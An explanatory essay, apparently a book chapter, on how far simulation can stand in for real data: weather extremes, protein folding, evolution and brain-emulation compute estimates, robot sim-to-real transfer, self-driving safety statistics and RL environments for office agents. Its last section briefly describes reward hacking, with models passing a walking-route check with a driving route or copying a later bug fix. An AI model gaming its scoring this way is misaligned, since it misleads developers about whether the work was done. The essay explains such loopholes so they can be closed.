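Learned models may also fail in conditions unlike those in their training data. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that learned weather models underestimate how often temperature records fall and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that earlier studies had mostly tested models trained on squared error, which predict averages and therefore mute extremes. They compared ensembles instead, using land temperatures in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 11–21% for the operational version of GenCast, a learned model. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but its probabilities for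 records were still less accurate than GenCast's.

The disagreement is largely about scoring. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that HRES predicts records much more often than the learned models do. This helps HRES if researchers look only at occasions when a record was broken, because a model that predicts records more often tends to miss fewer of them. It hurts HRES if false alarms count heavily.

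Which heat records were broken in 2022 depends on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 cases in ECMWF's operational data and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models clearly won when judged by the operational data, while the results were mixed with ERA5. The learned models also did better when judged by readings from 5,778 weather stations. This is good evidence that learned ensembles can handle heat records, but it covers only one year and one variable.

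A local heat record is also not necessarily new to the model, because its training data may include the same heat somewhere else. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this more directly in 2025 by removing all strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from the training data of a model called FourCastNet. The retrained model could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

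A much warmer climate would be unlike the data a learned model was trained on everywhere in the world. The basic equations of physics would still hold, although the approximate formulas for clouds might not. NeuralGCM, a 2024 model from Google that combines physical equations with learned parts, can reproduce several decades of recent climate when given the sea temperatures, but its developers acknowledged that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Nobody can measure the weather of 2080 yet, so any training examples from such a climate have to come from simulation.

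### When the process is the question

Some researchers want to know how a protein folds as well as its final shape. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues found that most of their proteins followed one main route, in which the chain took on its overall layout before most of the contacts between distant residues had formed. Even a perfect prediction of the final shape would not reveal the route. Protein G, for example, contains two hairpins, where the chain doubles back on itself. The second hairpin forms first in the natural protein, but the first forms first in a redesigned version with the same overall shape. The Anton simulation of an intermediate version showed both routes.

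AlphaFold also tends to predict the shape most likely to appear in the database of laboratory structures. Many proteins work by switching between shapes, and a drug may bind to one that the protein takes only occasionally. BioEmu, published by Microsoft researchers in 2025, generates thousands of possible shapes an hour on a single GPU, in roughly the proportions in which they should occur. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, about 25 times as much as in the Anton study. BioEmu can suggest which rare shapes exist and how common they are, but it does not show in what order a protein moves between them or how long each change takes. To learn that, researchers still have to simulate or measure the motion.

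## Could intelligence be produced by simulating evolution or a brain?

Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Genes varied at random, and the variants that helped animals reproduce became more common. A computer can imitate this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each one with a *fitness function* and makes randomly altered copies of the best. If such a search can produce a mind, people with enough computing power could build one without learning how it works. They might also skip the search by scanning a human brain and running the copy on a computer.

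### The argument from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the case for repeating evolution in three steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It did not need extraordinary luck to do so.
3. Before long, people will be able to run genetic algorithms with as much searching power as evolution had.

If all three are true, genetic algorithms should eventually produce human-level intelligence. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have made a looser argument, that if blind evolution could find a design for intelligence, engineers should be able to find one by some method. That argument doesn't require a computer of any particular size, but it relies on the engineers' insight, so it has little bearing on whether computation can replace insight.

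### How much computation did evolution use?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She wanted to forecast when AI would transform the world, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she treated computation as the main bottleneck. One of her six estimates of the computation required is based on evolution. All the nervous systems alive at any moment perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, and they have existed for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or hundreds of millions of years. Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

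As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate of the compute used in a training run was about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Evolution used 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> times as much. If developers kept increasing their largest runs about fivefold every year, as they have in recent years, they would match evolution's total in about 20 years.

That growth would be very hard to sustain. If the 2025 run cost $500 million, repeating evolution at the same price per operation would cost $10<sup>23</sup>, roughly a billion times what the world economy produces in a year, so nearly all the growth would have to come from cheaper computation. Shulman and Bostrom reported that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, closing the gap would take 96 years.

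The total also depends on how closely a simulation has to imitate each neuron. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world contains about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. They assume there are 10<sup>19</sup> insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to include other animals. Cotra's figure then comes to only one operation per neuron per second. Very simple models of a neuron take about 1,000, and a realistic model of its electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Simulating all these neurons for a billion years would require about 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP with the simple models and 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP with the realistic one.

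Other estimates are lower. In *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, Ahuja and Schmidt put the upper limit at 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, that would shorten the wait by only a year, so whether the growth can last matters much more than the exact total.

### The missing environment

All these figures leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which natural evolution did not require. Suppose simulating one insect's body and surroundings took a billion operations per second. Doing this for 10<sup>19</sup> insects would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP per second, a thousand times Cotra's figure for all nervous systems. Putting the evolving brains into real robots would avoid this computation, but the robots could not run faster than real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think repeating the important steps of evolution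 might then take millions of years.

They reply that a faithful copy of nature is probably not the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly, and a short test might reveal an animal's abilities without the need to simulate its whole life. This is plausible, since AlphaZero became superhuman in a world consisting of a board and some pieces, but it learned only to play board games. To simulate the environment with less computing power, somebody has to know which simple tests would lead to general intelligence, and the original argument didn't require that insight.

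### Did evolution just get lucky?

People cannot simply infer from their own existence that intelligence evolves easily. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Philosophers call this an *observation selection effect*. If intelligence evolves on only one Earth-like planet in a million, repeating evolution reliably could take a million planets' worth of computation, which would raise Cotra's estimate to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP.

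Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. The people know this but cannot see the coin or each other. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, they should reason as if someone had picked them at random from everyone who exists. People exist in either case, so their existence is not evidence for either result, and they should think heads and tails equally likely. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that a person's own existence is evidence that many people exist, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads.

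The Self-Indication Assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers would then exist. It favours this view so strongly that hardly any biological evidence could count against it. Many people also find it hard to accept that, under this assumption, anyone who sees even a tiny chance that the universe contains infinitely many people like themselves must become certain that it does.

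People who reject it must look at the details of evolution. Moravec's example of the octopus is useful because the selection effect guarantees only that humans evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved good memories and tool use, as did crows and elephants. So evolving a clever animal from a simple nervous system is probably not very hard. However, nervous systems may have evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence.

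Timing provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a row, each of which would normally take longer than the whole time a planet can support life. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. The Earth should be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, of which 1.1 billion remain. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears as early as it did on Earth is

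(4.4 / 5.5)<sup>n</sup>

This probability is 21% for seven hard steps but about 1% for 20, so there were probably few hard steps. The same reasoning suggests that at most one occurred after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six million years ago.

But this limits only the number of hard steps, and any one of them could still be almost impossible. Imagine that people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and that we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one of the locks takes a million years to pick on average, those who succeed will usually have opened it in about a quarter of an hour. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared on Earth much earlier, so he thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has.

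The selection effect therefore weakens the argument without refuting it. It weakens it less if the hardest steps in evolution came before nervous systems, because programmers can start with artificial neurons instead of evolving cells first.

### Searching more cleverly than nature

Programmers also don't have to reproduce evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection was for traits like resistance to parasites, and it favoured intelligence only when the benefits outweighed the need for more food and a longer childhood. Mutations that have always been fatal also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good way to tell which.

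Modern training methods give an idea of how much computation an insight can save. Suppose a neural network has a billion adjustable weights, and its developers want to know how a small change in each would affect its score. Changing them one at a time would take a billion runs. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works backwards through the network from its error and finds all billion answers with about as much computation as three runs. Its inventors needed an insight into calculus, but not into how intelligence works. Language models save still more computation by learning from human writing, which contains much of what evolution and culture have already discovered.

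Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021, arguing that biological quantities cannot predict what engineers will need, because that depends on methods nobody has invented yet. He also pointed out that earlier forecasters had based their estimates on one human brain's computation, whereas Cotra's approach called for about ten trillion times as much. Both numbers come from biology, and there is no biological reason to choose one over the other. Moravec's early forecasts, which relied on the computing power of a brain, show how wrong such forecasts can be. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors*.

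Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method as a way to set limits on the date, though he agrees with most criticisms he has heard. This is a reasonable use of the evolution estimate, which describes a very wasteful method that worked at least once. The estimate is a firm upper limit only if evolution was not very lucky and the simulated environment can be simple. Cotra's report has not done well as a prediction of the date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits it with predicting the current AI boom, but says its forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

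### Copying a brain

The other proposal is to copy a brain that already works. A *whole brain emulation* would have to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

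Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the work into three stages:

1. **Scan the brain.** Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show the connections between neurons, called synapses.
2. **Interpret the images.** Software traces each neuron through the slices, finds its synapses, and estimates what type of cell it is and how strong its connections are.
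3. **Run the model.** A computer repeatedly updates every part, while also simulating a body and its surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that simulating a brain requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. Programmers can run an old computer's software on a new machine by imitating how the old processor and memory behave, without knowing how the software works. To simulate a brain, they would need a complete list of its parts and the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours. Memory and reasoning should then appear, even if nobody knows how the brain produces them.

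The plan also requires *scale separation*, meaning that small-scale details affect larger-scale behaviour only in ways that a simple rule can summarise. A computer has this property, since one can predict its calculations from ones and zeros without following the electrons, but turbulent fluids do not. Nobody knows whether the brain has it, or at what level of detail, and the computation required varies enormously with the answer.

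| What the model follows | FLOP per second for a human brain | When Sandberg and Bostrom expected a $1 million computer to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity in small pieces of each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044–2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111–2201 |

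In an informal poll at the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, most participants expected one of the first three rows to be enough. The 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used in the 2025 training run could simulate one brain for about 16 years at the level of firing neurons, but for only 14 hours at the level of electrical activity. Simulating the body and surroundings would add little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that convincing input for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of the lowest figure for the brain.

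### Why computing power may not be the bottleneck

Researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, using very simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take only about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. A single modern chip is fast enough for this, but its 288 gigabytes of memory cannot hold the one or two terabytes the model needs. At this scale, storing and moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic.

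The larger difficulty is knowing what to simulate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the same study, says the main barrier is "not hardware or algorithms" but a shortage of good experimental data. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal very little about the chemicals and receptors that determine what a connection does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares scanning a brain to reading the weights of an artificial neural network, which are of little use to someone who doesn't know what each unit does with its inputs.

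To find that out, researchers have to record neurons in a living animal, preferably while switching some of them on or off. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in a tiny worm. In mice, the limit is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argues instead that the main challenge has shifted from collecting data to building and validating models. The two views are closer than they sound, because the data that have become plentiful are mostly wiring diagrams, while testing a model requires recordings of neural activity.

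### Worms, flies and mice

A complete wiring diagram, or *connectome*, is not a working emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe researchers' progress on both, and *Research Report*, from the same project's website, gives approximate neuron counts.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, in about ten individuals | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
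| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Activity that controls eye position; responses to moving surroundings |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Activity of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Activity in the cortex, but no behaviour |

In 1986, biologists published the first connectome of the worm C. elegans, which has only a few hundred neurons. Yet Carboncopies says that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one that small.

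In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have gone much further with the fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual body, which performed several behaviours. Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had "uploaded" a fly. But *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists asked how the model could control the body when the model apparently lacked the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

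Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues released a counterexample. They connected the simulated nervous system of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The combination learned to walk.

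Eon had also used reinforcement learning to join the model's parts together, so the model's ability to walk is not good evidence that the fly's own wiring produced the walk. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus suspects that any random network might have done as well. Eon could test this by scrambling the connections and training the model again. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, conceded that the model was not a "full blown copy of a fly". The feeding and grooming results are stronger evidence that wiring matters, because those models correctly predicted how particular neurons would respond.

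Work on the mouse is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* announced a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the whole mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. The simulation tracks the voltage in many small pieces of each neuron, but only in a resting state. Researchers have densely mapped only one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons, so the simulation's builders must have inferred most of its wiring from general patterns. It therefore represents a typical mouse cortex rather than that of a particular mouse.

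In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). Better software has since reduced the need for corrections. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the first worm connectome. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The largest piece of human brain imaged at this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

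## How well does training in simulation carry over to robots and cars?

A real robot cannot practise faster than real time, and it wears out as it learns. Engineers therefore often train a *policy*, the network that chooses a robot's actions, in simulation, where a graphics chip can run thousands of robots at once and falls damage no hardware. They then copy the policy to the real machine, where it usually performs worse. This drop in performance is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

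### How a simulator misleads a learner

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many ways simulators differ from the real world. Contact causes some of the worst errors. When a finger presses on an object, the surfaces deform, and the finger may stick, slip or lose its hold. To save computation, most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, and many let them touch only at single points. Friction is also hard to measure and changes as surfaces wear.

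Sensors and motors cause further errors. Many simulators add simple random noise to sensor readings, but a real depth camera makes larger errors at some distances and loses data at the edges of objects. Most simulated motors deliver the requested force instantly, while real ones respond late. A delay of 50 milliseconds leaves a robot's hand 10 centimetres behind a ball moving at two metres per second.

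Training can make these errors matter more, because it favours whatever scores best, including movements that work only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose a robot has to hold up a 100-gram object, which weighs 0.98 newtons, between two fingers, and the training rewards a gentle grip. If each finger presses with force N, friction can support a weight of up to 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.8 in the simulator, the policy learns to press with just over 0.61 newtons. If the real value is 0.7, holding the object takes 0.70 newtons, so the robot drops it every time. More training in the same simulator would only bring the grip closer to the simulated minimum, which is too weak for the real object.

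### Domain randomisation

The most common remedy is to train the policy in many different simulated worlds, none of which has to be exactly right. This is *domain randomisation*, and it works as follows:

1. Engineers choose which properties of the simulator to vary, such as friction, weight, motor delay and lighting, and set a range for each.
2. At the start of every rollout, the simulator picks a random value for each property.
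3. The policy practises in all these worlds without access to the values, and training rewards good performance across them.
4. Engineers copy the policy to the real robot. If the ranges were wide enough, reality looks like one more variant.

In the example, if μ varies between 0.5 and 1, a fixed grip needs at least 0.98 newtons to hold the object in every simulated world. That grip also works at the real value of 0.7, but it is tighter than necessary and could break a fragile object such as an egg.

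*Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose left ankle bushing has worn down by 0.2 millimetres after 1,200 hours of use. If the policy has already trained on simulated ankles with similar wear, engineers don't need to measure it, but they do need to know which properties matter and roughly how much they could vary.

### Using measurements from the real robot

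Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate. In *system identification*, they send the same commands to the real and simulated robots, compare the movements, and adjust the simulator until they match. But different settings can produce the same movement. A one-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 takes the same force to push steadily across a table as a half-kilogram block with a coefficient of 1. A simulator with the wrong pair will correctly predict the force needed to push the block, but not the force needed to lift it.

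Adjusting the settings cannot fix a simulator that leaves something out, such as the bending of a soft object. Some researchers train a second network to predict and correct the simulator's errors. Others continue training the policy on the real robot (*fine-tuning*), or mix real and simulated examples from the start. A few real attempts would show that a grip of 0.61 newtons is too weak. Training this way takes much less real practice than learning the whole task on the robot.

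### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

In 2019, OpenAI used domain randomisation to teach a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to learn to carry out the moves (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). It trained entirely in simulation, accumulating about 13,000 years of practice over several months.

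The researchers had a program choose the ranges. Training began in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. The program regularly tested the policy with one property set to the edge of its range, then widened the range if the policy did well or narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, the strength of gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

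They then gave the real hand ten attempts with each way of tracking the cube's faces:

| How the system tracked the faces | Success with 15 face rotations | Success with 26 face rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The 20% in the top row represents only two successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The full sequence had 26 rotations, more than almost any scrambled cube needs, and 17 flips of the whole cube, for a total of 43 moves. If the moves were independent, a 20% chance of completing all of them would mean that the hand got each one right about 96% of the time. To finish nine times out of ten, it would need to get each one right 99.75% of the time.

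Results on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of requested positions, show how much the randomisation helped. A policy trained with ranges chosen by hand averaged 42.5 turns in a row in simulation, out of a possible 50, but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges and the same training time, a policy averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The policy that scored higher in simulation therefore did worse in reality. A version with much more training reached 32 on the real hand.

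The effect on vision was even larger. Without randomisation, the network that estimated the cube's orientation was off by 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones, about as bad as random guessing. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

People still contributed a good deal of insight. For example, Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the real robot's finger joints bend one after the other, so they added tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand to reproduce this.

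### Walking, handling objects and housework

Training in simulation has worked especially well for movement. Aljalbout and colleagues report that four-legged robots trained this way can cross difficult terrain, that the method now works for two-legged robots too, and that drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing.

A lecture in Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on deep reinforcement learning, explains a common way to train robots to walk. A "teacher" policy first learns with information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact friction under each foot. A "student" policy learns to imitate the teacher using only recent readings from the robot's own sensors. If a foot has just slipped, those readings reflect it, so the student can adjust to slippery ground without measuring friction directly.

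Walking probably transfers from simulation better than handling objects does, because much of the physics involves the robot's own body, which engineers can measure, and because the robot can correct a small mistake with its next step. A robot hand must handle an enormous variety of objects, and one slip may end the attempt. Simulation-trained robots can rearrange objects on a table and assemble parts, but factories and warehouses need them to do so very reliably, and a robot that succeeds 95% of the time still fails 50 times in 1,000 attempts. According to the newsletter *Fifty Failures a Day*, the sim-to-real gap remains a key barrier in industry despite more than $30 billion of investment in robotics over 18 months.

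Housework is harder still, as Moravec's paradox suggests. Most humanoid robots still learn in simulators or from people who control them remotely, according to Scientific American. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2025 that the gap would close in a few years. Six months later Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had replied to Sutton's essay, wrote that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives 2030 as his median estimate for when robots will run households entirely on their own.

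Brooks predicts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the billions spent on training humanoid robots will not give them skilled hands. Part of his argument concerns touch. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch (Fortune, 2025). Simulation doesn't easily close the gap between human and robot touch, because simulated touch sensors are often idealised.

### Will robots learn the way language models did?

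In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder expects robot learning to follow the same path as language models. Language models were first trained to imitate text from the web, then more carefully chosen examples, and were later trained on whole problems with reinforcement learning. Vedder thinks reinforcement learning made them more reliable because it taught them to catch their own mistakes.

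He says robots are still in the imitation phase and have no equivalent of the web to learn from. He expects imitation to leave them unreliable, and thinks it would be impractical for people to demonstrate corrections for every new task. He is therefore highly confident in a method he calls "real to (traditional) sim to real". Developers would rebuild a real task in an ordinary physics simulator, let the robot practise there, and then return the robot to the real task. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes a similar system, which turns one real task into thousands of simulated variations.

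Vedder points out that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without task-specific training, after learning from first-person videos of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots. This is good evidence that imitation can work at scale, but little evidence about whether reinforcement learning in simulation will make robots reliable. Unlike a Lean proof, which would pass the same checker in use as in training, a grip that works in a simulator may fail on a real object. *The Three Eras of Robot Learning* (2026) makes the same comparison with language models, but adds that robots have to cope with physical contact.

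Others put more weight on real experience. Levine says in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data* that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations, and proposes that robots improve from their own experience on the job. Learning this way avoids the errors of a simulator but is much slower. Collecting 13,000 years of practice in one year would take 13,000 robots working without a break. Yann LeCun is betting that a different kind of model could learn from far less experience.

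The first two positions are more similar than they seem. Vedder's method starts from real tasks, and Aljalbout and colleagues cite several studies in which adding real data to simulated data improved the results. The evidence so far favours using both kinds of data, although nobody knows how much real data a household robot would need.

### Simulators that learn from video

Engineers can also train a neural network to act as the simulator, so they don't have to write equations for friction or draw every object by hand. This *learned world model* takes recent camera images and an action, such as turning the steering wheel, and generates what the camera would see next. It then uses that output as input for the next step.

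Waymo (2026) uses a learned world model to train and test its self-driving system. The model is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other vehicles, or replay a real drive to see what would have happened if the car had not given way. Nvidia teaches a related technique for robots, in which a model called Cosmos generates extra training data.

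Small errors add up as the model's output becomes its next input, and Waymo acknowledges that long scenes are harder to keep stable. A learned simulator also has the fewest examples of rare events, which is a more serious problem because these events cause many of the worst accidents. The weather model trained without examples of strong cyclones could not forecast one accurately. Waymo says that most simulators in its industry learn only from data companies collect on the road. Genie's broader training lets Waymo simulate things its cars have never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant.

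That should help with what an elephant looks like, but probably less with how it reacts when a car brakes in front of it. Waymo's announcement shows many examples but gives no measurements of their accuracy, and if an event has never happened to a car, there is no real case to compare the simulation with. Such scenes are still useful for finding faults. If the car hits a simulated elephant, engineers can investigate, and a false alarm does little harm. Using the same scenes to prove that a car is safe requires much more trust in the simulator.

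### Proving that a car is safe

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a fatality rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e<sup>−rn</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one, n must be large enough that a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

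n = ln 20 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles (report quoted in Smith, 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*). No developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, according to Fortune (2016).

A car with half the human fatality rate would probably fail this test, because it would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the test would have to continue to about 435 million miles in total without another. Proving a specific improvement takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that the statistical method behind such estimates is inaccurate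 for small numbers of crashes.

Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) at Waymo compared injury crashes with human benchmarks after 7.14 million miles. Waymo has since reported 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The reported difference is 35 crashes, which implies about three instead of 38. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but the comparison is Waymo's own and does not measure deaths separately.

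Simulation can remove most of the uneventful miles from testing a self-driving car. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of the car once in a million miles, and dies one time in 100. This would cause one death per 100 million miles, so estimating the one-in-100 chance to within about 10% would require around 100 deaths, or 10 billion miles of real driving. Engineers could instead run 10,000 simulations that start a few seconds before the child appears. They can repeat these after every software update, whereas miles driven with the old software may be poor evidence of how safely the new version drives.

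However, simulation cannot show how often children run into the road, which has to be measured from real driving or accident records. The one-in-100 chance also depends on how accurate the simulator is. If the simulated brakes work too well on wet roads and the true chance is two in 100, more rollouts will not correct the error. Engineers can check the simulator's predictions against common events such as hard braking, but they have to assume that it is equally accurate for fatal crashes.

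A simulation may leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. If one of them occurs once in 200 million miles, cars would have to drive about 600 million real miles to have a 95% chance of meeting it.

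## Can office work, business and social life be simulated well enough to learn from?

Much office work already happens on a computer, so simulating it does not require modelling friction or wet roads. Developers can copy the software people use and let a language model practise on the copy. They call this a *reinforcement learning environment*, a simulated task in which a model learns by trial and error from a scoring rule.

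*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests how well AI systems operate a computer. In a typical task, an employee wants to submit an expense claim. The starting state is a desktop with receipts, a guide to the claims website, an inbox, bank records and an earlier expense report. The model's tools let it look at the screen, click and type. During the task, a new email changes what the model has to do, and the model can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the employee, who is played by a program. The scoring rule is another program, which inspects the finished claim. A reset then restores the original desktop for the next attempt.

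Researchers use the scores in a test like this to compare models. In training, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the training program makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing because no attempt is better than another. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that developers want a success rate of at least 2–3%. A group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success if the success rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if the rate is 0.1%.

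### What practice costs

More faithful copies of an application cost more. SemiAnalysis puts a simple copy of a website at about $20,000, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of Slack, the office chat program. As a rough guide to build time, if a developer costs $50 an hour, $20,000 pays for at most ten weeks of one person's work, and $300,000 for about three years. Each task costs another $200 to $2,000, and one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

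Running the tasks often costs more than buying them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if the task is used in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments and uses this figure to argue that laboratories should pay more for them, but the arithmetic is reasonable. Longer tasks cost more to run. According to Steel.dev, a website that tracks test results, one run of Claude Opus 4.7 through the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 cost about $3,870, or about $36 per attempt. At that rate, 64 attempts at one task would cost about $2,300.

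Suppose a company buys the $300,000 copy of Slack and 300 tasks at $1,000 each, then spends $2,400 per task on computation. The total is $1.32 million, or $4,400 per task, and more than half of that is for computation.

Checking takes a lot of work because models find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a task may ask for the shortest walking route while the scoring program checks only which places the route passes through, so a driving route gets full marks. A model fixing a bug may look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to close such loopholes. OSWorld 2.0 had two people complete every task by hand, then studied the attempts of several AI models for tricks nobody had anticipated. It also looked for cases where the scoring program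 rejects good work because of harmless formatting differences.

The value of the learning depends on how much of it transfers to real work. If the $1.32 million raises a model's score by 20 points in the copy and half of that gain transfers, each point of real improvement costs $132,000. If only a tenth transfers, each point costs $660,000.

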